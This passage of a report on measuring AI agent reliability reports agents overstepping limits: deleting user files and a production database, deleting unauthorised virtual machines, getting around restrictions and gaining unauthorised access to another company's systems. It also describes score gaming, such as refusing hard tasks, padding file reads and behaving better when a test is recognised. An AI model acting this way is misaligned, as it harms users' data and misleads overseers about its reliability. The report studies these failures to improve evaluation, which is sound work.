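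Rabanser and colleagues also recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working without supervision. They think human review explains why AI coding assistants became popular despite their imperfect reliability.

Supervised agents can reasonably be held to a lower standard of reliability if the supervision works. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks and its reviewer catches 80% of the failures, 2% get through, the same as for an unsupervised agent that succeeds 98% of the time. But a reviewer may pay less attention as an agent improves. If the agent's failure rate fell to 5% and the reviewer caught only half of the failures, 2.5% would get through, up from 2%.

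A reviewer also needs evidence of what the agent did, because its final report may be false. Supervised agents can therefore be less consistent than unattended ones, but their reports need to be just as honest.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards may be too late to undo a mistake. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion but can't always recover a deleted folder. OpenAI's documentation for its Codex agent describes a setting that asks for approval only where mistakes are likely to be serious. Codex can edit files freely in its working folder but must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that uses the network. It must also ask before using any connected tool labelled as destructive. This saves the user from approving every small step, though the last rule works only if the developer has labelled the tool correctly.

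### When persistence does harm

An agent that keeps working until the job is done can cause serious damage if it doesn't stop when it should. In July 2026, Nolan reported that several developers had complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Matt Shumer, an investor, said an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost everything on a Mac after working alone for more than an hour. Bruno Lemos, a developer at the software company Unlayer, said the same model had wiped a production database, the live data behind a working product. The model's later output attributed the accidental deletion to tests it had run.

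OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files (Willison, 2026). The deletions were most common when users had given Codex full access to their computers without its usual protections. The model tried to change the home folder setting to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the actual home folder. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said such deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even with full access. It promised to add safeguards and steer users towards safer settings.

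If OpenAI's explanation is right, these deletions are weak evidence that persistence is dangerous. An agent that gave up easily could make the same mistake, although one that works alone for an hour has more chances to. Better instructions about when to stop might not have helped, because the model deleted the home folder by accident.

The GPT-5.6 system card describes a clearer case of harmful persistence. A user at OpenAI authorised the model to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. A test that only counted deleted machines would have given it full marks, even though the model later acknowledged that the user might have lost unsaved work.

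This agent was industrious but went beyond the limits of its instructions. In people, industriousness and dependability are separate facets of conscientiousness, and evaluations of agents should measure them separately too.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though such actions were still rare. The company suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort is part of the cause, and found that instructions to be especially persistent could make the problem worse. In the AutoLab tests, several models scored higher in a scaffold with instructions to keep improving their work. A developer who uses such instructions to raise an agent's follow-through score could therefore make the agent more likely to overstep its permissions, which the score would not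 show. Nolan reports a more serious case in which two OpenAI models gained unauthorised access to another company's systems during a test.

Developers can reduce this kind of persistence without making a model less capable. In a test that begins just after an agent has met a warning or restriction, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs at the highest reasoning effort. The more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI built the test after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on those tasks. But most of the tasks had low stakes, so the result doesn't show how Astra would behave when more depended on finishing the job.

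Complaints have continued about at least one other GPT-6 model. In an unverified report, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol for damage that cost more than $10,000.

### Scoring unauthorised actions

A follow-through score needs to be paired with a score for unauthorised actions because agents that finish equally often can do different amounts of damage. OpenAI measures both in a test where an agent must complete a difficult task without overwriting a user's changes and data. One score counts the runs in which the agent overwrote nothing it should have left alone. The other counts the runs in which it also completed the task correctly. The table uses these scores to divide the runs into three outcomes.

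| Model | Completed the task safely | Failed without overwriting data | Overwrote data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 41% | 27% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task safely at the same rate, but Sol overwrote data in five more of every 100 runs. This might not matter to a user with good backups, but a user without them should prefer GPT-5.5. The comparison may be slightly biased against Sol, because OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to make them cautious in this test. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, overwrote data most often, so a lack of skill can be as damaging as too much persistence.

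An agent that does nothing gets full marks for avoiding harm, so testers also need to score completion, as in the Wajo test. An agent can also appear safe by asking permission at every step, which leaves much of the work to the user. OpenAI has an evaluation for this, which counts unnecessary requests for confirmation as a way of avoiding the task.

Clear rules about when to ask for confirmation can greatly reduce unauthorised actions. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without a written confirmation policy and 7.4% with one. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The tests were designed to provoke mistakes, so these rates are much higher than users should expect in ordinary work. But the differences show that a score for unauthorised actions, like one for diligence,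 applies only to a model with the instructions it had during the test. Anyone who publishes such a score should therefore publish those instructions too.

Testers must also decide whether to count violations per task or per opportunity. Suppose one agent gives up early and meets a restriction in only 50% of its tasks, but gets around it in 20% of those. A more persistent agent meets a restriction in 90% of its tasks and gets around it in 12% of those. The first agent commits 10 violations per 100 tasks and the second 10.8, so the first looks slightly safer even though it is much more likely to break a restriction when it meets one. OpenAI's test of warnings avoids this problem by starting every run at the restriction. To predict the number of violations in its own work, a company would also need to know how often its agents will meet restrictions.

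## What would routine reporting require, and how could it mislead?

A developer who wants to publish how rarely an agent fails needs far more test runs than one who publishes only an average. The runs are fairly cheap, but it is harder to find enough different tasks, keep errors out of the answer key, and repeat the test whenever the product changes.

### How many runs it takes to show that failures are rare

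An agent that completes 100 runs without a failure may still fail 1% of the time, because an agent with that failure rate will get through 100 runs unscathed 37% of the time. Statisticians therefore look for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. If the failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

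p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The result is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 a run at September 2025 prices. The table applies that price to several targets.

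| Success rate to show | Runs needed with no failures | Cost | Runs needed with one failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | $110 | 95 | $170 |
| 99% | 300 | $550 | 470 | $870 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | $5,500 | 4,700 | $8,700 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | $55,000 | 47,000 | $87,000 |

These are costs for one agent doing one kind of work. They could be much higher or lower for a particular model, since Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for the same amount of input text. They also leave out human labour. If a person spent ten minutes reading each run's log to check whether the agent had skipped anything, 3,000 runs would take 500 hours.

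An agent has to be much more reliable than the 99% target to have a good chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. One that succeeds on 99.5% of runs has only a 22% chance of doing so. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that an agent's success rate is below 99%.

### When runs share tasks

The 3/n rule assumes that each run is an independent random sample of the work the agent will do. A tester who runs 30 tasks ten times each also has 300 runs, but learns much less about tasks outside those 30.

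*The test your agent never took*, a blog post from LayerLens, a company that offers repeat evaluations, compares two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on the same 500 software problems. The scores were 70.6% and 72.8%, but the result changed on 53 problems. Based on these figures, about 26% of the variation in results comes from chance within each task and the rest from differences between tasks. LayerLens acknowledges that faults in the test system may have caused some of the changes.

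That 74% is the intraclass correlation, ρ. With m runs per task, a standard approximation for the number of independent runs that n runs are worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.74, running 30 tasks ten times each gives only about as much information as 39 independent runs. A perfect record would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 8% instead of 1%. With the Princeton study's 26 airline tasks, run five times each, a perfect record would put the upper bound at about 9%. These figures are rough because an agent that rarely fails may have a different ρ.

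A tester who wants to show that failures are rare should therefore spend most of the budget on new tasks. Measuring consistency still requires repeats, but a few per task may be enough. LayerLens suggests three to five. Microsoft's Thinkingbox benchmark runs each of its 507 business workflows 20 times, which would cost about $18,700 per model at $1.84 a run. According to LayerLens, the strongest model passed 65.36% of the workflows on one attempt and 25.25% on all 20.

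Better statistics can also help. In a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in a score. They tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. The approach cannot make up for tasks that don't resemble the agent's real work.

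### Faulty answer keys

Errors in an answer key limit how reliable any agent can appear, and repeating the test does not raise that limit. To show that an agent is 99.9% reliable, a tester needs a key with fewer than one error in 1,000 answers. The benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues had to clean up fell far short of that standard.

Testers who recheck every failure should also check a random sample of the passes, because a faulty answer key or automatic grader may accept bad work too. Rechecking only the failures can raise the score but never lower it. By the 3/n rule, a person would have to check about 300 passes without finding a mistake to show that fewer than 1% are wrong.

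The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent testers from nine countries and the European Union, likewise recommends comparing automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score. This is a particular risk for diligence because a program can count opened files much more easily than it can judge whether a legal review was complete.

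### When scores expire

A reliability score may be out of date because companies change their products after testing. Within about six weeks in spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that it later blamed for complaints about quality. Customers may not know about such changes. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model without notice and keep its name, and that resellers may supply a compressed version under the original name.

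*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026), a review of how established engineering methods apply to AI, treats evidence as valid only for the configuration that produced it. It recommends that developers document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever the change affects. Running a 3,000-run test every week would cost about $290,000 a year, while a weekly 300-run test would cost about $29,000. The smaller test would easily reveal a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 3%, which would produce about nine failures, but it would probably miss a rise to 0.3%.

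Ordinary use can supply many more runs, provided the company records how much work the agent did as well as how often it failed. Pan and colleagues show why both matter, using tests of self-driving cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They counted disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high because it had driven far fewer miles.

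The driving data also show why clustering matters outside the laboratory. Waymo's disengagements per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but when Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation in the monthly counts, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change. A company that treated its agent's failures as independent could report an improvement that was only noise.

### One score or several?

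Buyers like a single score because they have to choose one product, but a combined score depends on its weights, and no choice of weights is neutral. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.61 for consistency, 0.95 for robustness and 0.80 for predictability. Equal weights give a combined score of 0.79. If consistency gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the score is 0.74. Other weights could produce anything from 0.61 to 0.95.

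A company choosing an agent for a particular job can avoid this problem by using its own costs to set the weights, as the shop did in the refund example. Someone publishing a score for every customer has no such costs to use, so separate scores are more useful.

Separate scores can also hide rare disasters, as the Princeton safety score does. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), to which Narayanan's team contributed, recommends that testers report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. Reports should also include the upper bound on how often such disasters could happen, because zero deleted databases in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of one deletion in every 100 runs.

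### How people could game the scores

An agent can easily reduce its errors by refusing hard tasks. Pan and colleagues count an agent as successful when it recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the matter to a person. This is sensible when a refund request is doubtful, but it would give a perfect score to an agent that handed back everything. Suppose one agent attempts 60 of 100 tasks and gets 59 right, while another attempts all 100 and gets 90 right. If testers leave out refusals, the first agent scores 98% and the second 90%. Testers should instead publish how many tasks each agent got right, handed back and got wrong, which is 59, 40 and 1 for the first agent and 90, 0 and 10 for the second. They should also include tasks that a competent agent ought to finish, to reveal needless refusals.

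A developer can raise a consistency score by making an agent fail consistently. Suppose an agent always solves 60 of 100 tasks and has an even chance of solving each of the other 40. Its average is 80%, and its consistency under Princeton's formula is 0.60 over many runs. If the developer makes it give up on those 40 tasks, its consistency rises to 1, the maximum, while its average falls to 60%. Publishing pass^k removes the incentive to do this, since pass^5 would fall slightly, from 61% to 60%.

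Thoroughness scores encourage padding. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if even one distinctive line reached the model. That was reasonable for agents that didn't know the rule, but an agent trained on this measure might display the first few lines of every file and read no further. Testers can plant defects at random places in the files and score how many the agent finds. They also need to count false alarms, or an agent could score well by reporting a problem in every file. Publishing the cost of each run would expose agents that do a lot of extra work without finding more defects.

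An agent may also work more carefully when it recognises a test, much as the supermarket cashiers' speed under observation was a poor guide to their speed on shift. The best remedy is to mix test jobs into ordinary work and compare the agent's logs from both. If it opens every file in test jobs but skips some in similar customer jobs, the test score is misleading. Customers would have to let someone examine their logs, and the test jobs would have to look ordinary, without clues such as a folder named after a well-known benchmark.

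Even if the agent behaves normally, developers can mislead readers by repeating a test and publishing only the best result. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If its developer repeats the 300-run test 20 times, the chance that at least one test has no failures is about 63%. Extending a test after each failure until the result looks good causes a similar problem. Developers should announce the number of runs in advance and publish every result, including those from abandoned tests.

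Outsiders could check many of these things if developers published their agents' logs, as Princeton University recommends. But published logs reveal the tasks, and later models may train on those tasks. The international network's guide suggests keeping questions or answers private for this reason. A tester could still give auditors the logs immediately, then publish them once the tasks are no longer in use.

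### What standards and law ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to perform consistently but doesn't specify how consistently. These systems include AI in sensitive uses such as biometric identification and AI in some products already covered by other safety laws. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, they must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and perform consistently in both respects throughout their lifetime. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

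The disclosure rule is narrower, requiring providers to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't explicitly require them to publish results from repeated runs or say how much of a job the system completes, so a provider could publish an average success rate without showing how much the results vary. The article does direct the Commission to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually fill this gap. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, interprets the robustness duty as resilience against disruptions to performance. Under that interpretation, the duty may not clearly cover an agent that skips files under ordinary conditions.

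These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. They will apply to the listed sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

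In the United States, NIST's guidance on evaluation is voluntary, and much of it has been published as drafts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced one draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, which covers language models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. Princeton researchers complained that the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because consistency is worth measuring for its own sake. Both views are reasonable, because the first suits estimating an average precisely and the second suits measuring consistency.

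NIST's later drafts address other questions. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method that organisations can use to build tests around their own goals, including tests of agents. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft in November on measuring uplift, or how much AI improves what people can do. The draft is open for comment until 22 February.

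The international network's guide does not cover agent reliability and refers readers instead to Rabanser and colleagues, METR and NIST's draft. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way, a category that would include most tests of diligence. But it says that testers measuring reliability or typical performance must make sure the results reflect how the model would perform in practice.

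Pan and colleagues ask for more than any of these documents does. They want a company to write a "reliability case" before it gives a system more autonomy. The case would define failure, state the conditions the system will work under and present the evidence. They add two qualities to Princeton's four: whether people can detect and reverse the system's failures, and whether they can audit and constrain its decisions. They would also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. That rule would be hard to enforce because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not be how it reached the answer.

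OpenAI's latest system cards already include some results from repeated attempts and some related to diligence, but most of these results concern security and unauthorised actions. A customer can't learn from them how often a model will complete the same ordinary job five times out of five, or how many files it will skip in a long review.
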